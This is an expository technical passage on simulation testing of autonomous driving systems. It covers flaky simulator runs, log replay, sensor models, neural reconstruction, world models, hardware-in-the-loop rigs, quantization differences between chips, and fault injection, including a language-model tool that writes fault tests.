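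Osikowicz and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a newer version of CARLA and a newer end-to-end system, TransFuser++. They ran each of 220 standard scenarios ten times and counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any type varied between runs. A scenario in which the car hit one vehicle in one run and two in the next would count, even though the car failed both times. By this measure, 96 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes accelerated and cut in ahead of the test car, causing a severe crash. In other runs it stayed further back, and the test car had a lighter collision and finished the route.

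In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs had already diverged by the third set of sensor readings, about a tenth of a second after the start. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that most of the variation comes from how the simulator sets up each scene, which suggests that developers could remove much of it. They also mention a known fault in how this version of CARLA detects collisions, so some verdicts may have changed because of the oracle. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving system, gave flaky results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

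### How many runs are enough

Suppose a message-order fault makes the car hit the pedestrian in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass is then 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Runs | 1 − 0.9ⁿ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 28 | 94.8% |
| 29 | 95.3% |

The team needs 29 runs of a scenario for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 10% of runs. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. Ten runs of a scenario would still miss that fault about a third of the time. Detecting rarer faults takes many more runs. In early tests by Chance and colleagues, 3 of 1,000 runs deviated by about 10 cm and the other 997 were practically identical. At that rate, 100 runs would show no deviation 74% of the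 time, and a 95% chance of seeing one would take almost 1,000 runs.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) cites a study that ran 811 tests 10,000 times each. Ten runs revealed only about 26% of the flaky tests, and 1,000 runs revealed 67%.

If a team reruns each failed test and accepts a pass, it will catch a build with the 10% fault only 1% of the time, because the build has to fail twice in a row. The team will dismiss nine out of ten genuine failures as noise. It can just as easily credit a repair that did nothing. If the old build fails two of ten runs and the new build fails none, the repair may seem to have worked, but two failures spread at random over the 20 runs would both fall among the old build's ten about 24% of the time.

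To reduce the number of runs needed, Amini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a single run whether a test's results would vary noticeably. At least 89% of the tests it flagged did vary, and it flagged at least 76% of the tests that varied. A team could use such a classifier to choose which tests to rerun, though it would miss some that needed rerunning.

### Repeatable runs and varied timing

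An engineer looking for the cause of a crash needs to reproduce it. One common method, *delta debugging*, removes parts of a failing test step by step until only the parts that cause the failure remain. If the test is flaky, it may pass by chance after she removes something irrelevant, such as a parked car, and she may wrongly conclude that the car mattered. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adapts the method to such tests and distinguishes randomness in the algorithm from variation in the simulator and other infrastructure. A fixed seed can remove the first but may not affect the second.

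Another approach is to make only part of the system repeatable. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the messages between a driving system's modules during a full simulation, then replays them to rerun the planner alone. This reproduced all 658 collision failures from the full tests deterministically and took 44% to 78% less time. The replay is open loop, so an engineer who changes the planner still needs to run a closed-loop test.

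Complete repeatability can hide a fault, though. If the message-order fault appears only when the position arrives after the planner starts, and lockstep always delivers it before then, the test will pass every time. The 29-run calculation no longer applies, because repeating an identical run adds no information.

A flaky simulator does not solve this problem, because its variation comes from the test computer and may be nothing like the variation in a car. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat non-determinism as separate from the *reality gap*, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the same situation in reality. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses running the same tests in several simulators and giving more weight to results they agree on. This can filter out the quirks of one simulator, but simulators that all run in lockstep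 can all miss the same timing fault.

A team can instead vary the timing on purpose. It draws each delay at random from the range it has measured on the onboard computer, changes the order of messages within the limits the real system allows, and stores the random seed with the result. If the simulator and software are otherwise deterministic, an engineer can reproduce a collision by rerunning the simulation with the same seed.

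## Producing the inputs: recorded logs, sensor models and learned simulators

At every step of a test, the simulator has to give the software data to process, such as a camera image, a lidar scan or a list of objects. Developers produce these data in four main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What the software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | a recording of a real drive | the recorded sensor data, unchanged |
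| Sensor models | a virtual 3D street and a description of each sensor | data calculated for the car's current position |
| Neural reconstruction | a recording of a real drive | new views of the recorded street from the car's current position |
| World model | recent images, the car's motion and often a layout of the road and its users | images that a neural network generates step by step |

Except in log replay, the developer also has to decide how the other road users move.

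### Log replay

Log replay is an open-loop test on a recorded drive. The recording contains details that are hard to model, such as a dirty lens or low sun on a wet road, and nobody has to build a virtual street. However, the recording shows the street only from the recorded car's positions.

Suppose the team recorded the pedestrian scene with an older build. The car started braking 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian appeared and stopped 0.5 m short of them. The new build recognises the pedestrian sooner, from a shoulder and a leg visible beside the van, and commands full braking 0.2 seconds earlier. On a real street the car would now stop 3.5 m short, but the replayed images still show the older build's drive.

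| Time after the pedestrian appears | Distance to the pedestrian in the recorded images | Distance the new build should see |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 12.7 m | 13.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 6.8 m | 8.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.9 m | 4.9 m |
| car at rest | 0.5 m | 3.5 m |

The recorded speed is wrong too, because it stays at 15 m/s for 0.2 seconds after the new build commands full braking. A monitor that checks the brakes could mistake this for a brake failure and trigger an emergency response, from which the team would learn nothing about the build. The replay is reliable only until the new build's commands differ from the recorded car's, which is long enough to compare when each build first detects the pedestrian and first brakes.

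The pedestrian's behaviour is also fixed. If they hesitated in the recording because the car was approaching fast, they hesitate at the same moment in every replay, even if the new build would have approached more slowly.

### Physics-based sensor models

A physics-based sensor model calculates sensor data for the car's current position, so the images always match the car's motion. The developer supplies a virtual street, with the shape and material of each surface, and a description of the sensor.

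For a camera, the simulator calculates the colour and brightness of each pixel. As *OASim* (2024) describes, game engines do this either by projecting each surface onto the image (*rasterization*) or by tracing light rays (*ray tracing*). People have to design the streets and vehicles, which is expensive, and *OASim* lists low photorealism and a lack of variety among road users as weaknesses. A detector trained on real photographs may miss a simulated pedestrian whose skin and clothing look like plastic, or detect one too easily against a plain wall.

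A lidar pulse that reflects off a pedestrian 20 m away returns after 40 m / (3 × 10⁸ m/s), or about 133 nanoseconds, and the sensor calculates the distance from that time. The sensor model follows each beam to the first surface it hits, estimates the strength of the reflection and discards returns too weak to detect. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 7 cm apart at 20 m, so a pedestrian 50 cm wide gets about seven points in each row, or three or four if the van hides half of the pedestrian.

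Small simplifications in a lidar model matter when only a few points land on an object. A real beam widens with distance, so one pulse can hit both the edge of a van and a pedestrian behind it. A rotating lidar that makes ten turns per second takes 100 ms to complete a scan, and a car moving at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time, which distorts the scan. A model that computes the whole scan at a single instant leaves out this distortion, so it can't reveal a fault in the code that corrects it.

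Radar is harder to model. It measures distance from the delay of a radio echo and speed from the change in its frequency. For a 77 GHz radar approaching a stationary object at 15 m/s, the frequency rises by 2 × 15 × 77 × 10⁹ / (3 × 10⁸), or 7,700 Hz. The echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a pedestrian at 40 m returns a sixteenth as much power as one at 20 m. Radio waves also bounce off the road and the van, so a radar may receive an echo from someone behind the van or detect an object where there is none. A model that traces a single ray straight to each object produces neither effect.

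Position and motion sensors need much simpler models. A common one adds a constant offset and random noise to the true value. Lambertini and colleagues add modelled noise to their racing car's simulated sensors and can inject further noise or an offset to represent drift.

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that errors can come from the virtual scene as well as from the sensor model. An accurate lidar model still gives the wrong result if a simulated van's windows reflect like painted steel.

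### Traffic that reacts

A simulator can let the test car move freely while the other road users follow their recorded paths. Suppose that in the recording of the pedestrian scene, a following car stopped 2 m behind the test car. With the new build, the test car stops 3 m earlier, so the replayed car hits it from behind. A real driver would probably have seen the brake lights and stopped earlier too.

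For this reason, *OPTED* (2026), which fine-tunes driving models in simulation, counts only front and side collisions. Including rear collisions can change the result of a comparison. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares two driving policies in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator. One collided in 6.9% of scenes and the other in 4.2%, but rear collisions made up 5.3 and 3.0 percentage points of those totals. The policies differed much less in front collisions (1.0% and 0.9%) and side collisions (0.6% and 0.4%). If the following cars replayed recordings, most of the improvement may have little to do with safer driving. However, ignoring rear collisions can hide bad driving, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause one.

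*Reactive* traffic models let other road users respond to the tested car. The simplest models use rules, such as making a simulated driver brake whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below the distance travelled in two seconds. These drivers are predictable and easy to debug, but they get distracted or misjudge a gap only if someone programs them to. A learned traffic model instead takes the map and road users' recent positions and predicts how each road user will move next. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces a learned traffic model for AlpaSim, based on a method called CAT-K.

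Reactive road users can also hide faults. If a simulated pedestrian jumps back whenever the car fails to slow down, the faulty build that waits for five frames passes the test. A model of road users learned from recordings also has few examples of how people respond to a car that drives badly, because the recordings contain few near misses. The team can run the scene twice, once with a pedestrian who reacts and once with one who keeps walking. If the car hits the pedestrian only in the second run, the pedestrian's reaction prevented the collision in the first.

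### Rebuilding a recorded street

Neural reconstruction combines the realism of a recording with the freedom to move the camera. Earlier simulators warped recorded images to fit a new viewpoint, but *OASim* notes that the results had visible flaws.

A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) is a neural network that represents one particular scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density, which is near zero in empty air and high at a solid surface. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through the scene and queries the network at many points along it. It converts each density σ into an opacity, α = 1 − exp(−σδ), where δ is the distance to the next point. It then adds up the colours:

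pixel colour = Σ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Each point contributes its colour cᵢ, dimmed by the points in front of it. If the first point has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, the first supplies 60% of the pixel's colour, the second supplies 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and the remaining 20% comes from further back. During training, an algorithm compares the drawn pixels with the recorded ones and adjusts the network until they match.

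*Gaussian splatting* uses the same rule for blending colours but stores the scene as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. The renderer projects them onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them. This is usually much faster because the renderer doesn't have to query a network at many points for every pixel.

*UniSim*, from the driverless-truck company Waabi, rebuilds a scene from a single recorded drive and generates data for several sensors. *NeuRAD* (2024) can move the test car and other road users, or add and remove them. This requires separating moving objects from the background. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto separates them before reconstruction. The company starts with images from seven cameras, lidar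 scans and the car's measured motion, and splits each scene into vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signals, road surface and background.

Fitting a separate model to each scene can take hours. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes an NVIDIA network, trained on about 40,000 driving clips, that predicts the Gaussians directly and rebuilds a 10- to 20-second scene in about 1.5 seconds. On Waymo's open data set, its images score 28.26 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the real ones, 2.01 decibels higher than the best competing method tested. This corresponds to a typical error of about 10 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 (255 × 10^(−28.26/20)). The score averages over the whole image, so it would hardly change if a distant pedestrian were badly smeared.

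AlpaSim runs policies in such scenes. NVIDIA supplied about 900 scenes with AlpaSim's first release, each 20 seconds long, for a total of about five hours of driving. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim moves the virtual cameras to the car's current position at every step and renders new images. It uses a separate map and ground surface to check whether the car has collided or left the road. The images can therefore be inconsistent with these checks. For example, a blurred patch in an image can look like an obstacle that the collision check does not include.

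### Where reconstructions break down

Reconstructions get worse as the tested car moves away from the recorded route. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* lists the resulting defects as blur, missing areas, ghost images and floating shapes. Driving models can stray far from that route. *FlashDrive* (2026) ran two versions of a driving model on 100 AlpaSim clips and reports maximum distances from the recorded path of 20.0 and 22.4 m. When it compared the cars' positions at the same moment, the errors were larger, at 35.2 and 32.8 m. A car can accumulate this second error without leaving its lane, by driving faster or slower than the recorded car.

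In the pedestrian scene, if a cautious build steers the car a metre towards the middle of the road as it approaches the van, the cameras should see around the van sooner. But the recorded car stayed close to the van, so its cameras never captured the pedestrian standing behind it. In *Instant NuRec*, moving Gaussians fade in and out around the times when the cameras recorded them. The simulated pedestrian could therefore appear no earlier than in the recording, and the test would not show the benefit of the cautious build's better view.

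Generative networks can repair flawed renderings. NVIDIA trained a version of its OmniDreams model to do this, using pairs of flawed and real images. The repair removes ghosting and blur, but where the recording has no information, the network generates something plausible. If it generates a sharp image of an empty pavement behind the van, for example, that is not evidence that the pavement was empty.

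The scoring software can be wrong as well. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the page for a public contest between driving policies, reports that some scenes produced violations even when the car followed the recorded path. In October 2026 the organisers corrected an error that had wrongly failed cars for leaving their permitted corridor, and they re-evaluated the existing results. Sending a simulated car along the recorded path is a simple check. If the real drive was uneventful and the simulated copy fails, the fault is in the simulator.

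### A shipped driving model in reconstructed scenes

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a production network trained on real images drives through such scenes. The study ran the network from openpilot, comma's driver-assistance system, with its shipped weights in 433 AlpaSim scenes with replayed traffic. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 m sideways from the route, and otherwise earned up to one point for its progress. The network scored zero in 247 scenes and averaged 0.377.

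Openpilot's failure rate of more than half in the simulator may not match its failure rate on the same streets. It has no input for a route and cannot turn at intersections, so some scenes required manoeuvres it was not designed for. The simulated images also differ from those of its own camera. Four other planners with no training in the simulator failed in at least half of the scenes, and Gao and colleagues say that these scores measure the mismatch with the simulator as much as the planners. In a second simulator, HUGSIM, openpilot often stalled and completed only 22% of the route on average. It had the best collision score of the systems tested because stalling kept it from hitting things.

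The code that connects the network to the simulator also changed the score. The average was 0.377 with a layer that sets the car's speed from the bends ahead and the distance to the vehicle in front, and 0.245 when openpilot's planned path went straight to AlpaSim's controller.

They then trained parts of the network in similar scenes and added a route input. The average score rose to 0.907, and only about 35 scenes scored zero. The training changed the weights by only 3.9%, but the result is a different build, so its score is not evidence about the openpilot that comma ships. A team that wants to keep its production weights has to find out how much the rendered images contribute to the failures. It can render the street from the exact positions of the recorded car and compare the network's outputs on the rendered and real images. If the network detects a pedestrian in the real image but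 not in the rendered one, a later collision in that scene is weak evidence about the build.

### World models

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what the sensors will record next. A driving world model takes recent images and the car's latest action and generates the next images. It does not need a recording of the street it shows, so it can generate scenes that no test car has driven through.

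NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on about 21,500 hours of driving video from 15 countries. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes how it works with AlpaSim:

1. AlpaSim updates the positions of the car and the other road users and sends them to the server that runs OmniDreams.
2. The server draws a simplified view for each camera, with lines for the lanes and boxes for the road users.
3. OmniDreams turns this view into realistic images, guided by its earlier images and a text description of the weather and light.
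4. The driving policy processes the images and plans the car's next movements.

The box fixes where the pedestrian is, how large they are and which way they are heading. The network fills in the rest, including their clothing and whether they seem to have noticed the car. When generating a single camera view, the model has direct access only to the first frame and the last 24 frames (0.8 seconds). A pedestrian who disappears behind the van for two seconds may therefore look different when they reappear.

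OmniDreams also generates its images in *chunks* of 8 frames for one camera or 16 frames for four cameras. AlpaSim fixes the car's path at the start of each chunk. Suppose the pedestrian first appears in the second frame of a 16-frame chunk. At 30 frames per second, the next chunk starts half a second later. Even if the software detects the pedestrian at once, the car cannot begin to brake until then, and it hits the pedestrian at about 6 m/s. With 8-frame chunks, the longest wait is 0.23 seconds, which leaves only 0.1 seconds for the software and the brakes. NVIDIA considered letting the policy change course during a chunk, but the new images would still arrive only after the chunk had ended.

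The quality of generated video falls during a run. NVIDIA measured this with the *Fréchet video distance*, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos and is lower when they are more alike. In 20-second runs, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. A pedestrian who steps out after 18 seconds therefore appears in less realistic video than one who steps out after two. Generating video faster can also reduce its quality. One high-end graphics processor can generate 68 frames per second for a single camera, but this requires a faster decoder, which raised the distance from 24.8 to 45.4 in a separate test on short clips.

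Waymo (2026) describes a world model that generates both camera images and lidar data. Waymo's engineers can control the car's actions, the layout of the scene and the behaviour of other road users, and can use text to change the weather or create a new scene. The examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down, but gives no measurements. The model's lidar data for rare scenes would be especially hard to check, since there may be no real lidar recording of, for example, an elephant in the road.

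GAIA is a series of world models from Wayve, a British developer of driving software. *GAIA-2* (2025) generates matching videos for several cameras, in British, American and German settings. MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely* reports that GAIA-3, launched in December 2025, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2. Autonomous Vehicle International relays Wayve's claims that simulated tests with GAIA-3 closely match real driving and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. The second claim is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a fall from 50% to 10%, for example, would still leave many unusable tests.

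### When the simulator and the software learn from the same data

When a company trains its world model and its driving software on recordings from the same fleet, both can have the same gaps. If the recordings contain nobody on a mobility scooter, the detector won't have learned to recognise one, and the world model is unlikely to generate one unprompted. An engineer can ask for a scooter, but the world model may generate something closer to a pedestrian or a cyclist, which the detector recognises easily. The car then stops and passes the test, but the team still doesn't know whether it would stop for a real person on a scooter.

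Even a large data set lacks some rare events. If an event occurs on average once in 100,000 hours of driving, the chance that a random sample of 21,500 hours contains no example is e^(−0.215), or about 81%. NVIDIA searches for rare scenes, which improves the odds of including them, but only for scenes that someone thought to look for and that the fleet had recorded.

Waymo makes a related criticism of simulators trained only on a company's own driving data. It built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a much wider range of videos. That training should help the model depict a mobility scooter, but it helps less with lidar. Ordinary video contains no lidar data, so Waymo had to train the model separately to produce output for its own sensors.

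The simulator and the software can share internal signals or a whole model, as well as data. *GAIA-2* can take internal signals from a proprietary driving model as one of its inputs. If that model represents a scooter rider and a pedestrian in the same way, the simulator cannot use those signals to tell them apart. NVIDIA turned OmniDreams itself into a driving policy, the one that collided in 4.2% of scenes in the AlpaSim comparison. If such a policy is tested on images from the same model, it may handle that model's mistakes better than an unrelated policy would, and the test would then overstate how well it drives.

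Overlap between training and test recordings is easier to measure. Gao and colleagues found that some of their training data came from the same drives as 68 of the 100 routes in Odyssey, another simulated benchmark. Their policy showed no clear advantage on those routes compared with other systems. The estimated difference was 1.4 points, with a margin of about 13 points either way, so a substantial advantage remains possible.

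A team can keep some recordings out of both training sets, ideally those from whole cities rather than random clips from streets that appear in both sets. Testing on these recordings can reveal memorised streets, but it can't reveal the missing scooter, because the recordings come from the same fleet. For that, the team needs a source outside the fleet, such as crash reports or a 3D scooter model built from hand measurements and placed in a game-engine simulator. If the detector misses the simulated scooter, the simulated image may be the cause, so an engineer should repeat the test with a real scooter parked in front of the real camera.

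## Connecting the real onboard computer

A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test uses the operating system, drivers and accelerator chip that ship with the car, so it can reveal faults that don't appear on a desktop. But the simulator has to produce signals that the onboard computer accepts, and produce them on time.

### From the simulator to the computer and back

For the pedestrian scene, a HIL rig repeats this cycle:

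1. The simulator renders an image for each camera from the car's current position.
2. Interface hardware converts the images and the simulated wheel speeds into the signals that the onboard computer expects from real sensors.
3. The computer detects the pedestrian, plans a stop and sends a braking command, typically over a CAN bus, a pair of wires that carries short messages between a car's computers.
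4. The plant model reads the command and calculates the car's new speed and position.

How the rig delivers the images determines how much of the camera system the test covers.

| Connection | What the computer receives | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | images as network messages | lens, image sensor, camera cable, camera driver |
| Camera signal card | the electrical signal of a camera | lens, image sensor |
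| Screen in front of the real camera | the real camera's output | the light and depth of a real street |

An Ethernet cable is the cheapest option, but many car cameras send their images as a fast serial signal. AImotive's *End-to-end HiL Testing with aiSim to Maximize Coverage* describes custom cards that generate this signal from live simulated images. With these cards, the test also covers the hardware-facing code, firmware and hardware settings that the company's SIL tests leave out. AImotive, which develops the simulator, gives no figures for the faults it found this way.

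In *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*, Kaiser, Groß and colleagues (2025) put a screen in front of an automated shuttle bus's camera, so their test includes the lens and the image sensor. But a screen cannot match the brightness of low sun, and everything on it is at the same distance from the lens.

Drone rigs are usually simpler. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes a flight controller that exchanges messages with a host computer over a serial or Ethernet link. It also warns engineers to isolate the hardware, because a command meant for the simulated drone could start a real motor.

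### A budget in milliseconds

In the pedestrian scene, the car has to start slowing within 333 ms of when the pedestrian appears. Suppose the steps take the following times on the real car and on the rig.

| Step | Real car | HIL rig |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for two camera frames | up to 200 ms | up to 200 ms |
| Capture the image (car) or render and convert it (rig) | 10 ms | 30 ms |
| Detect the pedestrian | 30 ms | 30 ms |
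| Plan the stop | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| Send the command over the bus | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Build up brake pressure (modelled on the rig) | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Total | 300 ms | 320 ms |
| Result | stops 0.5 m short | stops 0.2 m short |

The rig is 20 ms slower only because rendering takes longer than capturing a real image. If a crowded street takes another 50 ms to render, the total rises to 370 ms and the simulated car hits the pedestrian at about 3 m/s, although the real car would have stopped.

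Engineers can correct the total delay by shortening the modelled brake delay from 40 to 20 ms. But the images still arrive 20 ms late compared with the wheel speeds, and software that combines the two may misplace a pedestrian by 0.3 m.

The plant model also has to run in real time. If it takes 12 ms to compute each 10 ms step, it is two seconds behind after ten simulated seconds.

### Late commands

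On a HIL rig, the software's running time depends on the scene, as it does on the road. In *ADDT*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a rig called the Autonomous Driving Digital Twin and measured its driving software's response time as they added objects to the scene. With more than 40 objects in view, the software consistently exceeded 100 ms, the limit they consider necessary to match the safety of a human driver. The real recordings they used for comparison had too few crowded scenes to show this. In the pedestrian example, an extra 50 ms of computing would raise the real car's total to 350 ms, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 2 m/s.

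*SWIFT* (2026) shows that delayed commands can make driving much worse. A driving system drove 220 simulated routes with each of three random seeds, and the simulator applied every command late. With a delay of 100 ms, the system succeeded on 52% of the routes. With 1,000 ms, it succeeded on fewer than 1%, and its driving score fell from 75.6 to 11.3. This drop comes from infrequent decisions as well as late ones, because the system made its next decision only after the previous command took effect, so at 1,000 ms it decided just once per second.

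Developers can replay measured delays or imitate slow computing with the method in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), which skips decisions and holds the last steering, throttle and brake command for a whole number of simulation steps. With 50 ms steps, this method cannot represent a 120 ms delay exactly. A HIL rig also produces unexpected delays, for example when a logging program briefly occupies the processor.

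### Memory, heat and restarts

A desktop usually has far more memory than an onboard computer. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026), which runs a two-armed robot from a small Jetson computer, selects only control policies that can keep the control loop running within 8 GB. Some memory faults take time to appear. A program that leaks 1 MB per second fills 2 GB of spare memory in about 33 minutes. A ten-second pedestrian scene will not reveal that leak, even on the real computer, so engineers also need runs as long as a real drive.

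Engineers also need long runs to test how the computer performs when it heats up. A hot processor lowers its clock speed. If the speed halves, detection takes 60 ms instead of 30, and the extra 30 ms uses up almost all of the 33 ms to spare in the real car's latency budget. A rig in an air-conditioned laboratory may never get that hot, so the engineers may have to heat the computer to the temperature it would reach in a parked car in summer.

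With the real connections in place, engineers can also unplug a camera during a run, or delay or corrupt bus messages. They can check whether the device driver reports the fault and whether the software slows the car. They can also cut the computer's power. If the computer takes 20 seconds to restart, a car that keeps travelling at 15 m/s covers 300 m without new commands, so the test should show whether a separate brake controller takes over.

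### The same network on a different chip

Large networks can run too slowly on the onboard computer. *ASENA* (2026) reports that a navigation policy for a humanoid robot took 2,735 ms per decision on the robot's computer. Developers often speed up a network through *quantization*, storing and processing its numbers with less precision. They usually train the network with 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32) and convert it to 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) or 8-bit integers (INT8) for the vehicle.

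In INT8, the software divides each number by a fixed scale and rounds it to one of 256 levels. The chip multiplies and adds these integers exactly, then rescales and rounds each sum for the next layer. Programs can differ in how they rescale and round. One might multiply a sum of 24,990 by 0.0001 and round the result, 2.499, to 2. Another might store the multiplier as 0.00010005, get 2.5002 and round it to 3.

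Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, measured the effect by running one INT8 image-classification network, with the same file and scales, on several processors and comparing the categories assigned to 1,000 images. The graphics processor and main processor of a Jetson AGX Orin, an onboard computer, disagreed on 39 images. Three pairs of main processors with different integer routines disagreed on 35 to 42 images, while two main processors that shared a routine agreed on all 1,000. The FP32 version also gave the same category for every image in each comparison Shin made.

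On the Jetson, overall accuracy was 76.2% on the graphics processor and 75.0% on the main processor, so comparing accuracy alone would miss most of the disagreements. Shin tested one unit of each device. A network that sorts images into many similar categories may also have more close calls than one that only detects pedestrians, so the 4% should not be read as a rate for driving software.

*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that INT8 can remove differences between ways of running a network on Arm processors. This is compatible with Shin's finding, because the two processors that agreed on every image were both Arm processors with the same integer routine. Agreement depends on the routine, and a desktop and an onboard accelerator will often use different ones.

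Similar differences appear in networks that make decisions. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested small language models on 1,999 questions about drone operations, running each model on a Mac and on an onboard computer with the same model file, prompt and random seed. One model's answers differed between the two machines on 56 questions, and another's on 224. Of those 224 questions, the second model answered 79 correctly only on the Mac and 59 correctly only on the onboard computer, so its overall scores differed by one percentage point.

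Results can vary even between runs on the same chip. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an operation that gave three different outputs on AMD hardware over 10,000 runs with identical inputs, but always the same output on NVIDIA hardware.

Shin also found a much more serious failure, in which a Qualcomm chip did not use the scales supplied with the network and the network's accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The network compiled and ran without an error message, and the same file worked correctly on a desktop. Using Qualcomm's quantization tool brought accuracy back to 73.5%. In another case, a missing library made a network run on the main processor instead of the graphics processor, again without a warning, so each result took 11.83 ms instead of 0.41 ms. A SIL test would not reveal either fault.

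### When a small change stops the car

A small difference in a network's output can matter more in closed loop. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) tested this with a simulated miniature car in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*. They removed over 90% of a driving network's parameters and retrained the rest to imitate the original. The smaller network and its FP16 version both passed all five driving tasks.

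The INT8 version failed both tasks that involved a stop sign. It would stop correctly about 20 cm before the line and then not move again. In the simpler task, it completed only three of eight runs. A second INT8 version, retrained to tolerate the lower precision, drove across the line in four of the eight runs. The original, larger network passed every task in INT8, so the failures came from quantizing the smaller network with this procedure.

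Comparing outputs would have wrongly favored the version that ran the stop sign over the one that stayed at the line, and it would have failed the larger INT8 network, which drove correctly. A back-to-back test like the one described earlier is therefore not enough to approve a quantized network.

Irfan and colleagues ran everything on an ordinary desktop processor. Their network had only 6,210 parameters, and larger networks may respond differently. *CrowdCC* (2026) tested networks that count people in images and also found that FP16 barely changed their sensitivity to poor images, while INT8 usually changed it more. A developer can look for such failures in SIL by running the INT8 version on a desktop. Shin's results suggest that the developer should then repeat the closed-loop tests with the compiled network on its intended chip.

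### Deliberate faults in the Autonomous Driving Digital Twin

Yu and colleagues built their rig to study what happens when sensors and computers fail. *FaultGene* later used the same workstation and Jetson set-up, with the camera and command rates given in the introduction. Here, a separate vehicle dynamics model runs alongside CARLA. The driving software uses a neural network to detect objects and conventional programs to plan the path and control the car.

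The software drove through three kinds of scenario: following another car, taking a sharp bend and overtaking. Yu and colleagues added three types of fault:

- *Dropped frames*: they delayed the time stamps of some camera images until the software rejected the images as too old.
- *Misaligned cameras*: they changed a camera's recorded position and direction.
- *Bit flips*: they changed single binary digits in the processor's registers while the software was running, as a hardware error might.

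A run failed if the car left its lane or hit another vehicle. The table gives the share of successful runs with dropped frames.

| Scenario | 1% dropped | 2% dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Overtaking had the worst results, probably because the car has to react quickly to other vehicles. The table doesn't include runs without dropped frames, so some of the overtaking failures may have had other causes.

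The pedestrian scene would also be sensitive to lost frames. If the camera loses 10% of its frames at random, there is a 19% chance that it loses at least one of the first two, and losing either one is enough for the car to hit the pedestrian.

Bit flips did the most damage in the control programs. In the sharp bend, one flip in these programs reduced the success rate to 90.7%, and five reduced it to 66.9%. Flips in the detection programs did less harm, which Yu and colleagues attribute to later steps that can mask or correct an error. These percentages apply only once flips have occurred, so a real car's failure rate would also depend on how often they occur.

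LLFI, the tool that flips bits in the main processor, works on an intermediate form of the program, before the compiler produces machine instructions, so a team that uses it tests a modified program instead of its production build.

### Writing fault tests with a language model

Preparing such tests by hand takes time because an engineer has to choose each fault's start time and severity for every scenario. *FaultGene* automates this with a language model. The model receives a working scenario, written as a short program, and a description of a fault. It returns a new program that adds the fault but keeps the same road, vehicles and manoeuvre.

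To train the model, the researchers ran its early programs on the rig. A second model compared videos of these runs with videos of tests that engineers had prepared by hand. The first model then revised its programs until the runs matched the engineers' tests closely enough and the fault had a visible effect. The researchers used 600 corrected programs for training and kept 200 other combinations of scenario and fault for evaluation.

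The baseline was a language model that wrote each program in one attempt, without this training. With the modular driving software, 68% of the baseline's programs compiled, and 81% of those ran to the end, so about 55% were usable. For *FaultGene*, the rates were 96% and 93%, so about 89% were usable. With PilotNet, a single network that steers from camera images, about 53% of the baseline's programs were usable, compared with about 85% of *FaultGene*'s.

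The trained model's tests also matched the intended scenes better, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.45 for the modular software. But the same tool calculated this score and guided the corrections during training, which probably favoured the trained model.

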